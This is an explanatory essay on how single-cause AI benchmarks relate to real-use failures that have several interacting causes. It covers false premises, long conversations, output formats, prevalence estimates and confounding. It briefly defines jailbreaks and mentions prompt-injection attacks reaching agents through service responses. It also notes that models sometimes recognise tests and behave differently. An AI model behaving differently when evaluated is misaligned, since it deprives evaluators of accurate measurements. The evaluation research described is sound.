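# Single-Cause Diagnostic Benchmarks and Failures with Several Causes in Real Use

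## Tests that isolate one cause, and failures that have several

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, usually by giving it a set of inputs and scoring its responses. Many evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use inputs that researchers wrote for the purpose. Each input contains one feature that might make a model fail, such as a false statement, and as little else as possible. But the messages people send to chatbots often contain several such features at once, and one feature can strengthen or weaken the effect of another. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and how to test models in light of it.

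Suppose a student preparing a class presentation on the history of AI has exchanged twenty messages with a chatbot and then writes, "ten minutes left!! explain the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019. JSON only, two fields, no other text." A careful answer would point out that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, but JSON is a rigid format for computer programs, and an answer with two fields has no obvious place for a correction. The false premise, the long conversation, the strict output format and the hurried tone may all affect the reply.

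Each of the four causes has its own test. For false premises, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300, such as that GPT-4 was released in 2019, and gave each one to eight models on its own. The models corrected between 80% and 99% of them. For long conversations, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models the same yes-or-no question at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21. In one version the earlier turns were empty procedural confirmations, so that only the length varied, and all three models became more accurate as length increased. For required formats, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, set the same mathematics, science and logic problems with and without a format such as JSON. All six models with downloadable weights lost accuracy on average, while three of the four commercial models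 lost little or nothing when the prompt merely requested the format. For hurried tone, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compares normal and urgent wordings of the same questions. Nearly all models gave shorter answers to the urgent wording, and their accuracy hardly changed on the two easier question sets.

A model could do well on all four and still tell the student about a controversy that never took place. Chen and colleagues came close to testing for that by also putting their premises inside ordinary task requests, which said who the user was, set a format and a word limit, and told the model to add nothing else. Some also mentioned a deadline the next day. GPT-5.1 wrote as though the premise were true in 0.7% of cases when the premise stood alone, and in 30% when it was inside a full request.

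### Causes, failures and graders

Here, a cause is a feature of an input or its surroundings that makes a failure more likely. Experimenters call it a factor when they vary it on purpose. In a single-cause test, one suspected cause is present and the tester holds the others fixed. A diagnostic benchmark is a set of such tests. Causes co-occur when the same input or conversation contains more than one of them. They interact when their combined effect differs from the effect predicted from their separate effects. That prediction requires a rule for combining effects, and the simplest rule is to add them.

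Causes can occur together without interacting. Chen and colleagues measured the separate effect of each of six additions to the bare premise. For GPT-5.1, the six increases sum to 28.4 percentage points, which would put the full request at 29.1%. They observed 30%, so the effects were close to additive. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same sum predicts 43%, but the observed rate was 58%, so the additions had a larger effect in combination than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect was smaller than the sum for DeepSeek-V3.2, where the predicted rate was 90% and the observed rate was 60%.

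It is not always clear what counts as one cause. "A long conversation" sounds like one, but in the experiment by Neergaard and colleagues, Qwen2.5 became less accurate with length only when the earlier turns nudged it towards the wrong answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), performance was 39% lower on average when users gave incomplete instructions over several turns than when they gave everything in one. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models that kept the full dialogue history got about six answers in ten right at the start, but only about one in ten after turn 20. Yet on easy dialogues, models given a verified summary instead of the full history still got more than eight in ten right over turns 21 to 100, so the number of turns cannot have been the problem there. Length, scattered instructions and misleading content are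 different causes that tend to occur in the same conversation. Most safety benchmarks contain none of them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 68% rely on isolated single turns.

Much of the testing has focused on three kinds of failure. A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request so that a model gives harmful help it would otherwise refuse. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Bias is treating people or groups differently when the facts of the case do not justify it.

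A grader is the person or model that decides whether an output contains the failure, and the measured failure rate depends a good deal on the grader's instructions. *MedRedFlag* (2026) covers real health questions that rest on false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88 of 100 questions, but it also gave the information that the mistaken question requested in 73 of 100, so it must often have done both. A grader checking these answers for a missing correction would report a 12% failure rate, while one checking the same answers for compliance would report 73%.

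### From failure rates to prevalence

Single-cause tests measure a conditional failure rate, which is how often a model fails given a certain kind of input. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester elicits, samples and scores outputs, and on which threat the tester has in mind. Jailbreak testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt obtains a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats this figure as an estimate whose meaning depends on a stated distribution of attacks. If the mix of attacks changes, the rate can change even though the model stays the same.

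Exposure is how often a kind of input occurs in real use. It varies from place to place, and estimates of it vary with who is counting. *CREPE* (2022) found false presuppositions in over 25% of questions from a Reddit forum, whereas an earlier research team had put the share at 10% for the same forum. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) studied 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, in which users left out context, expressed distress and asked leading questions. Each of these could cause a model to make a mistake, and one worried person could do all three.

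Prevalence is how often the failure occurs across all real use. The figure depends on whether researchers count turns or conversations, because a failure in 1% of turns will affect more than 1% of conversations if those turns are at all spread out across conversations. Researchers would ideally measure prevalence in production traffic, meaning the conversations and tasks that users bring to a released model.

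The three quantities fit together in an identity. Sort all inputs into types so that every input belongs to exactly one. Then

prevalence = sum over all types of (exposure × conditional failure rate).

This is the law of total probability. Yu and colleagues recommend a one-category version for safety benchmarks, which multiplies the share of harmful requests in a category that a model fails to refuse by that category's share of real queries. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common in a public collection of chats. The result is roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not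 follow from its inputs.) The calculation makes the large assumption that a model refuses harmful requests from ordinary users as often as it refuses those in the benchmark.

Co-occurring causes complicate the sum. Suppose there are two causes, A and B, with these invented but not outlandish numbers:

| Type of input | Exposure | Conditional failure rate | Failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
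| Neither A nor B | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| A only | 8% | 5% | 40 |
| B only | 8% | 4% | 32 |
| Both A and B | 4% | 30% | 120 |
| All inputs | 100% | 2.72% | 272 |

Prevalence is 2.72%. The inputs with both causes make up 4% of use and produce 44% of the failures.

A tester who has only single-cause results would see that A raises the failure rate by 4 points and B by 3, add both to the 1% baseline, and expect 8% when they occur together. Using 8% instead of 30% gives a prevalence of 1.84%, about a third too low.

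The tester may instead know the true joint rate of 30% but wrongly assume that A and B occur independently. A and B each occur in 12% of all inputs, so under that assumption only 1.44% would contain both, and the estimate is 2.16%. In fact 4% contain both, nearly three times as many. Hurry and a strict format could easily occur together, since both are common when people are trying to finish something.

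The two mistakes are connected. The failure rate for inputs with both causes is 1% + 4 + 3 + 22 points, where the last 22 points are the interaction. Prevalence is then the 1% baseline, plus 12% of 4 points, plus 12% of 3 points, plus 4% of 22 points. Only the last term contains the frequency of the combination. Without an interaction, that term would vanish, and single-cause results and the overall frequency of each cause would give the right prevalence, however often A and B occurred together. If there is an interaction, the tester needs both its size and the frequency of the combination, and single-cause tests measure neither.

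### Three senses in which a result can transfer

A test result transfers when it agrees with what happens in real use. There are three kinds of agreement, and a test may achieve one without the others.

Transfer of existence means that a failure found in the test also occurs in real use. This is the least demanding sense of transfer, and a single example can provide much of the evidence for it. If testers can reproduce a harmful output, the model is capable of producing it, though real users may never trigger it. Kaur notes that no number of clean results can show that the model is incapable of producing it. Inferring that a failure won't occur in real use because it didn't appear in the test is even less reliable. A failure that occurs on one input in a thousand has a 59% chance of never appearing in a test of 520 independent prompts, the size of the well-known jailbreak benchmark AdvBench.

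Transfer of ranking means that models rank in the same order in the test and in use. There is decent evidence for this outside language models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews the history of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising the contents of photographs. When other researchers rebuilt it using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same.

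Transfer of rate means that the numbers themselves match, and the ImageNet models' numbers did not. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) contains a similar result for nine benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Adding more tasks made the rankings more stable across evaluation conditions, but for several benchmarks the reliability of the scores themselves remained near zero. The study compares tests with other tests, so it does not show whether test results match results in real use.

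Interactions between causes can also change how models rank. A second model added to the table could fail on 1% of inputs with neither cause, 6% with only A, 5% with only B and 10% with both. It does worse than the first model on both single-cause tests, but in use it fails on 2.08% of inputs, against 2.72% for the first. A buyer who went by the benchmark would therefore pick the model that fails more often in use.

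### Where the views on testing part

One view is that testers should isolate one cause at a time, so that any difference in the outcome has one explanation. Another is that they should sample ordinary use, which preserves how often causes occur and which ones occur together. A third view favours factorial designs, which test combinations of factor levels so that interactions can be detected. Few researchers favour one approach exclusively, but they disagree about how much weight to give each, and the disagreement depends on three matters of fact.

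Whether causes interact enough to matter seems to depend on the model. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of output format, assigned persona and urgency on 164 programming problems. With all three constraints present, GPT-4o-mini always scored below what the sum of their separate effects would predict, by 7.6 points on average. The GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern. GPT-4o-mini's shortfall was mostly an expected improvement that did not appear, because several constraints had raised its score when used alone. Its worst triple combination scored 73.2%, against 73.8% with no constraints.

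Another question is whether test results transfer to real use. People may mean different things by this, since a company choosing between two models needs only the ranking, while a regulator with a fixed limit needs the rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give three reasons to doubt that the usual pre-release tests reveal real rates. The tests cover too few uses, they use inputs chosen for their difficulty, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Only the last is a problem with the model, and a defender of single-cause tests can accept the other two and reply that such tests were never meant to estimate rates.

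It is also unclear whether anyone can measure real rates well enough to check. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but they left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and they used another model as the grader. Outside researchers have public chat collections, which are smaller and may not resemble current use. Size matters because combinations quickly become rarer as they include more factors. A random sample of 10,000 inputs from the example above would contain about 400 with both A and B, but probably none with a combination that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. A tester who wants to study that combination has to write the inputs.

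## The case for isolating one cause at a time

Writing inputs by hand also lets a tester change one feature and keep everything else the same. Otherwise, it is hard to show that the feature caused a failure. Suppose a model fails more often in long conversations. The length may not be the cause, since people may have long conversations because their problems are hard. Collecting more conversations won't separate the two explanations, because hard problems and long conversations will still occur together. Researchers can adjust for difficulty when they analyse logs, but only if they have a decent measure of it.

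Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1980s, when critics complained that laboratory experiments were too unlike everyday life. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, replied that a close resemblance to everyday life can make evidence less useful. Suppose a freeway is wet, either because it rained or because somebody washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the freeway, but somebody could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a freeway, but they are much better evidence of rain because washing a road would not wet them. Likewise, a model's response to an odd-looking prompt can be the best evidence about why the model fails, provided that the rival explanations predict different responses.

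### A minimal pair and its control

Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in one sound and mean different things, as "bat" and "pat" do. In AI testing, a minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the suspected cause of a failure.

*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,179 prompts focused on a small flaw in how models write Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatted documents. In Markdown, a line of three backticks opens a block of code and another closes it. Models sometimes put a whole document inside such a block. If the document contains code blocks, the line meant to close the first inner block closes the outer one, and the rest of the document falls outside it. Using four backticks for the outer block would usually prevent this.

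One of the prompts asks for a Markdown document about a programming task, with a code example and its raw source, and ends, "Wrap your entire response in a fenced markdown code block." A second version omits that last sentence, and a third forbids wrapping the response. The task and the programming language are the same in all three. Lee and Kang also set the models to pick the most likely word at each step, so chance should account for very little of any difference between the responses.

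Nine models answered these prompts. When Lee and Kang compared the version that forbids the wrapper with the version that requires it, the outcomes differed in 4,513 pairs, and in 4,509 of those the model failed only when it had to use the wrapper. If the instruction made no difference, the split would have been roughly even.

This shows that the wrapper causes the failure, but not why. To test whether models lose track of anything nested, Lee and Kang asked for nested JSON, in which opening and closing braces look different. Every model produced valid JSON at every depth, including seven newer models tested later. So nesting alone does not explain the failure, and Lee and Kang mostly blame the identical opening and closing marks.

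JSON differs from Markdown in other ways too, so they also tried a closer control. Markdown accepts tildes in place of backticks, so some prompts told the models to use one mark outside and the other inside. This should have removed the problem altogether, but correct outputs rose from 7% to only 22% or 35%, depending on which mark went outside. By the benchmark's own length check, most outputs still had clashing marks, so the models had probably ignored the instruction, and a tester can't control whether they follow it.

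### Faults behind high scores

Tests of this kind attracted a lot of interest around 2019 and 2020, when language models were doing well on ordinary test sets and researchers suspected that some of the scores were undeserved. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right just by noticing that the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, and shortcuts like this one give the wrong answer on half of them. On that half, four models that had done well on the ordinary test mostly scored below 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

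*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that natural sentences can hide a model's faults. It tested whether BERT and RoBERTa could classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On sentences containing a negation, they were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. But on constructed sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74% of the time and RoBERTa 30%. Causes of failure occur together in ordinary text, and so do clues to the right answer. A critic who writes "not" probably gives other clues as well, so a model can often classify the sentence correctly without using the negation.

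The CheckList method uses a grid of language skills and test types to help testers decide which tests to write. A Microsoft team used it for about five hours and found many previously unknown bugs in a sentiment-analysis product that the team had already tested extensively.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) started from existing test items instead. Experts made small edits to items from ten datasets, usually changing the right answer, and models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items.

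### Rare and severe failures

Suppose a cause occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and a model fails in 20% of the conversations that contain it. A tester who writes 500 inputs with the cause can expect about 100 failures, which is enough to estimate the 20% to within about 4 points. A tester who reads 100,000 ordinary conversations can expect one with the cause and 0.2 failures. The sample has a 37% chance of not containing the cause and an 82% chance of not containing the failure. Even the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues had at OpenAI would contain only about 13 examples of the cause. To get 500 examples, the tester would need around 50 million conversations.

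Grading errors make the problem worse. If the grader wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, it will produce 100 false alarms in that sample of 100,000, and the flagged conversations will probably include no real failures.

Waiting for severe failures to appear in real use is also dangerous. If some rare wording gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it is better to discover this in testing than in the logs after release. But a tester can try the wording only if someone has thought of it, and people seem to need help thinking of what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to find faults in a model. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 fairly serious bugs each, while those given a short list of language skills to test found 5.5.

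### Comparing models

Ordinary use changes from month to month, so if failures become rarer in the logs, the model may have improved or the users may have changed. A fixed test rules out a change in users, and it may also show how the models changed. Lee and Kang gave their original prompts to seven newer models. The original nine models produced the right content with broken boundaries in 38% of outputs, and the newer ones did so in 10% to 31%. But when the prompt required a wrapper, six of the seven still failed at least 96% of the time. The newer models had mostly stopped adding unrequested wrappers, which the older models added 37% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had become much better at writing required wrappers, failing 35% of the time.

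The benchmark has nine families of conditions, each testing something different. One tests whether models add wrappers unprompted, another whether they choose a long enough outer line, and another whether a warning helps. Lee and Kang ranked 16 models on ten measures, and the median absolute correlation between pairs of rankings was only 0.36. If all the measures reflected one underlying skill, the models would rank in much the same order on each.

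Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied the same approach to 100 school mathematics problems. A language model rewrote them in seven ways, at up to five levels each. Six of the ways were supposed to leave the answer unchanged, and the seventh made the problem unanswerable. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed automatic checks that they did what they were meant to do. Golsefid gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025, and looked for the lowest level at which accuracy fell below 80% of the model's score on the original problems. For the six changes that preserve the answer, the levels were as follows, with a dash where accuracy never fell that far:

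| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

GPT-4o-mini seems fragile to irrelevant sentences and padding, and Phi-4-mini to typing errors. The levels are not quite comparable across models because Phi-4-mini has a lower starting score and can drop to 58% before it counts as failing, whereas the limit for o4-mini is 78%.

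Scores on the unanswerable problems depended on why the problems were unanswerable. All four models usually detected missing information, scoring 92% to 95%. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three scored 7% or 8%, and Phi-4-mini scored 47%. (GPT-4o-mini graded these answers, including its own.) Golsefid put the impossible premises at level 5, and they account for much of the drop in average accuracy at that level, from 98% to 65% for o4-mini. Someone who saw only the averages might think that any heavy enough change to a problem would defeat the models.

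### From cause to repair

Developers who know what causes a failure have some idea of what to change. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to match words because the training data contained few examples where word-matching gives the wrong answer. They added 30,000 examples built on the same patterns as HANS, with word-matching failing on half of them, and most of the models then did very well on HANS.

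Lee and Kang found that warning a model to use at least four backticks for the outer line reduced the average failure rate from 96% to 65%, whereas showing it a correct example reduced the rate by only 8 points. The effect of warnings varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 both failed at least 98% of the time when they had to use a wrapper, but across the warnings, Opus 4.5 failed 21% of the time and GLM-4.7 97%. A sentence in the prompt would therefore solve most of the problem for Opus 4.5 but would barely help GLM-4.7.

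### Existence and cause, not frequency

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments by arguing that they show what can happen, even if it rarely does. Defenders of single-cause tests can make the same argument. They claim that a failure exists and that a particular feature causes it, without claiming to know how often it happens.

Advocates of such tests also claim little for a pass. Gardner and colleagues write that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that a model has none. When commercial sentiment models passed some simple fairness tests, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail them.

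Lee and Kang's results show that a benchmark can establish that a failure exists without showing how often it happens in real use. In their main test, about 56% of outputs had broken boundaries. They then searched 1.84 million public conversations and picked out 248 requests for Markdown documents that were likely to contain code. On these, 16 models broke the boundaries about 2% of the time, and no model did so more than 5% of the time. The cause was the same, since outputs failed 17.5% of the time when the model had added a wrapper and 0.8% when it hadn't. But 17.5% is far below the 95.5% they measured when the prompt required a wrapper. One likely reason is that the failure requires both a wrapper and a code block inside it. Every prompt in the main test asks for code, while the real requests only made code likely.

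### Objections

Giving the same items to people helps check whether models fail these tests because the items are strange or badly written. Gardner and colleagues answered original and edited items from four of their datasets. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower. On HANS, crowd workers scored only 76%, against 92% for the ordinary test in an earlier study, so some of the items are confusing. But the workers made about as many mistakes on pairs where word-matching works as on pairs where it fails. The models were nearly perfect where it works and nearly always wrong where it fails, which general difficulty would not explain.

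Users have reported the same failure that LatentMD tests for in products from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so another complaint, that nobody would write such inputs, is false in its case. Testers can also start from real inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues took tweets addressed to airlines and changed only the place names, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial model changed its assessment in 21% of cases. Defenders of tests with no such link to real use can still cite Chow's argument that a realistic input may be unable to separate two explanations, but they can then no longer claim that the tests show how models behave in real use.

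A more practical worry is that developers will train on the test. McCoy and colleagues' repair could be described that way, so they checked whether it carried over to sentence types left out of the training data. BERT handled some of these well but scored 0% on passive sentences that imply the sentence they are paired with, probably because most passives in its training examples did not. BERT also improved on an unrelated set of sentences, so it had learned something that applied beyond the test, but it had not learned the whole rule.

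The usual remedy is to vary the details. When the prompt specified three backticks for the inner blocks, Claude Sonnet 5 chose a long enough outer fence 86% of the time, compared with 6% for four backticks and 21% for five. This pattern could arise without training on the benchmark, because three is the usual number, but a test that used only three would have missed it. Templates make new variants easy to produce. Variants help less if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

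The objection that isolating a cause can change the task is harder to answer. GPT-5.1 almost never went along with Chen and colleagues' false premises when they stood alone, but it often did when they were inside a full request, so a tester who used only bare premises would have missed the problem. Defenders can reply that isolating a cause only means varying it alone, which a tester can do by keeping the full request and swapping the false premise for a true one. This seems right, but the result then holds only for that request and others like it. The tester has to choose what stays fixed, and it is hard to choose well without knowing what people actually send.

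## The case for testing on ordinary use

Some researchers would collect what people send and test on that. The psychologist Egon Brunswik made the argument for this approach in the 1940s, against the experiments of his own field. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) wrote that the classical method follows a "rule of one variable", in which the experimenter varies one condition while holding the others constant, repeats this for each condition, and adds up the effects. He objected that conditions in the world are correlated, and that holding them constant destroys the correlations. In one of his own studies, people judged soldiers' intelligence and personality from photographs. The soldiers all wore the same clothes and held the same pose, so clothing couldn't sway the judges, but the results couldn't show how people judge strangers who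 dress as they like. He made much the same objection to factorial experiments, which usually set the correlations between conditions to zero.

Brunswik's alternative, representative design, samples situations from an environment and keeps their natural correlations. Psychologists already sampled people with some care but rarely sampled situations. Brunswik mentions a study in which 274 judges assessed intelligence from only 12 photographs, so its results might hold for other judges but hardly for other faces.

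To show that the method was feasible, he had an assistant interrupt a student during her ordinary day, ask her the size of what she was looking at, and then measure it. They did this in 174 situations and analysed 93 of them. On a logarithmic scale, her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99, though the largest object was around 100,000 times the size of the smallest.

The main advantage of testing AI models on ordinary use is statistical. Suppose 20 features of a conversation, each either present or absent, might affect whether a model fails. They form over a million combinations, too many to test one by one. But if the model fails in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will usually estimate that rate to within 0.3 percentage points, however many causes there are and however they interact. The sample will also include causes nobody has thought of, about as often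 as they occur in real use.

Brunswik admitted that full representative design was "a formidable task in practice". It is easier for AI companies because they already hold logs of conversations. They still have to decide which environment to sample, and the correlations can depend heavily on that choice. In the student's 93 situations, the size of an object had a correlation of 0.70 with the size of its image in her eye. When Brunswik left out objects under 10 centimetres, the correlation fell to 0.14. Correlations in consumer chats could easily differ as much from those in business requests.

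Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, also count a looser kind of design as representative, in which the experimenter creates the situations but preserves the properties of the environment. A tester could therefore write inputs that match the correlations found in logs, but only for features that somebody has measured.

### What prepared tests leave out

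Most safety benchmarks do not come close to either version. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks with a "Rumsfeld matrix", which classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. They classed 170 benchmarks (81%) as "known knowns", meaning that these test predefined risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that people have anticipated but do not yet fully understand. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers tend to ignore, and only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Only 72 of the 210 specify which risks they cover.

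A sample of ordinary use would help reveal unforeseen causes of failure, since it can include inputs that nobody predicted. It would help less with unforeseen kinds of failure. A grader told to look for false statements may miss an answer that is accurate but manipulative, so somebody would have to read at least some of the conversations without limiting themselves to a list of known failures.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify the distinction with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. This criticism is fair, but testing on real conversations would not answer it, because graders can reduce them to pass or fail as easily as invented ones. The exposure weighting that Yu and colleagues recommend helps with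 frequency but not severity.

Another gap is conversation length. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, looked for types of failure by grouping test items according to which models failed them. Two items that the same models fail may share a difficulty, even if one is about science and the other about arithmetic. Saban started with 18 models and 2,664 single-turn items from six benchmarks, kept the 1,253 items that at least one leading model failed, and got 25 groups. Most of these mixed items from several benchmarks.

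Saban then did the same with 363 multi-turn tasks and five models. This produced six groups and left about a quarter of the tasks ungrouped. Saban considers three of the groups unique to multi-turn dialogue. The largest has 162 tasks, most of them at the greatest conversational depth, and all five models failed them. In another, with 11 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about 70% of the time and the other models 85% to 100%. The published confidence intervals overlap (40% to 91.5% and 74.1% to 100%), although Saban writes that they do not. The third has ten tasks on which only DeepSeek-v3.2 did well, and Saban treats it as only a hypothesis.

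The remaining large group differs in the depth of its conversations, so a tester who used only single turns would have missed it. Its pattern of failures is not special, because Saban also lists 836 single-turn items as universal failures. A program generated the group's tasks, and they are not a sample of real use. They are good evidence for testing long conversations, but a tester could also do that with invented conversations.

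Another of Saban's results counts against random sampling. Saban tried to identify a new model's weakest areas with 50 items spread across the single-turn groups. The resulting ranking of weaknesses had an agreement of 0.81 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for 50 items chosen at random. A small random sample consists mostly of common kinds of items. With 500 items, the two methods were nearly equal.

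### Artificial and natural changes to images

Image recognition offers better evidence that prepared tests can mislead. Around 2020, researchers often tested whether a model was robust by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to photographs. Each is close to a single-cause test because the photograph otherwise stays the same. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They checked whether models that withstood such changes also coped with natural ones, such as new photographs collected in a different way or neighbouring frames of a video.

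A better model will usually do better on any set of images, so they had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on new photographs, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to models with no special training for robustness, and defined

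effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy that the curve predicts from the ordinary test.

Effective robustness to artificial changes carried over little, if at all, to new photographs. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt ImageNet test with new photographs. For adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes calculated to fool the model, the correlation was −0.05.

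Models trained to resist adversarial attacks were an exception. On neighbouring video frames, they did better than the curve predicted by an average of 6.7 points in one dataset and 4.9 in another, though this training usually lowered their overall accuracy. Training on larger and more varied collections of images also sometimes helped with several kinds of natural change, but the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

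Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average of all corruptions. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) followed this up and found that some selections of corruptions are much more predictive than others. Artificial tests can therefore help predict robustness to natural changes, but a tester needs natural data to find out which tests do. These results are for image classifiers, and the correlations may differ for chatbots.

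### Causes that occur together in logs

The main weakness of sampling ordinary use is that causes which occur together, like long conversations and hard problems, are difficult to tell apart. Suppose a strict output format raises a model's failure rate from 2% to 10%, and a hurried tone has no effect at all. Hurried people often ask for strict formats, so 10,000 logged conversations might look like this:

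| | Strict format | No strict format | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 60 failures in 600 | 8 failures in 400 | 6.8% |
| Not hurried | 90 failures in 900 | 162 failures in 8,100 | 2.8% |

Hurried conversations fail more than twice as often, so an analyst who looked only at the last column would conclude that hurry causes the failures. This is confounding, in which the apparent effect of one cause is due to another that tends to occur with it.

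Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem when they analysed attacks on AI agents. They used 24,000 agent runs to study how harmful instructions had reached the agent. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the instructions had arrived in a response from a service, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered them that way. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.63 to 2.02), where 1 means no difference, so the data could not show whether service responses were more dangerous than local files.

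Brunswik's answer to confounding was to separate the causes afterwards with statistics. This is easy in the table, where 10% of conversations with a strict format fail and 2% of the rest do, whether or not the user is hurried. But the analyst needs a record of the format and some conversations that contain one cause without the other. If 990 of the 1,000 hurried users had asked for a strict format, only ten conversations would show the effect of hurry alone.

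The overall failure rate is 3.2% whatever causes the failures. Regulators can ignore the causes if they only want that number, but developers have to consider them to lower it.

### When either cause would be enough

A developer could take a failed conversation, remove a suspected cause and run it again. This deals with confounding, since nothing else changes, but it can mislead when the failure is overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than were needed to produce it.

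Take the hurried student who wanted two fields of JSON about the release of GPT-4 "in 2019". Suppose that the model leaves out the correction whenever the format has no room for it, and also whenever the user seems rushed. Then replaying the message would give these results:

| Version of the message | Does the model correct the date? |
|---|---|
| As sent | No |
| Without the strict format | No |
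| Without the hurry | No |
| Without either | Yes |
| With the right year | There is nothing to correct |

Either the format or the hurry is enough to cause the failure when combined with the false premise, so removing only one of them changes nothing. A test that removes one cause at a time therefore wrongly rules out both. It identifies only the false premise, and the developer cannot stop users from getting dates wrong.

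The obvious remedy is to remove causes together as well as one at a time, and look for the smallest set whose removal prevents the failure. In the example, a developer who keeps the premise would find that both the format and the hurry have to be removed.

Another remedy is to divide the blame using Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. The evaluator starts with a message that has none of the three features, adds them one at a time, and notes which one triggers the failure. Each feature's share is the average of the results over all six possible orders. The false premise triggers the failure in four orders, the format in one and the hurry in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Unlike the remove-one test, this method assigns some of the blame to the format and the hurry.

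The shares can hide what a developer most needs to know, which is how many of the features to deal with. If the false premise is left in and only the other two features vary, each gets a share of one half, whether either alone is enough to cause the failure or the model fails only when both are present. But the developer has to deal with both features in the first case and only one in the second. It seems better to report the replay results themselves and use Shapley values only as a summary.

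*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested these methods in a simulated payment system where an agent could lose money because messages arrived late or not at all. Sharma planted the faults, so the right answers were known. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in every episode with a single harmful fault or with two faults that were harmful only together. It failed in all 70 episodes where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Searching for the smallest sufficient set of repairs and computing Shapley values each got all 70 right. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so each replay was exact.

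The simulation also gives a good reason to study causes in the conditions where they normally occur. When Sharma examined message reordering on its own, it never seemed to happen. With the other faults present, it accounted for a fifth of the messages that arrived at a different time, because messages could swap places only after delays had bunched them together.

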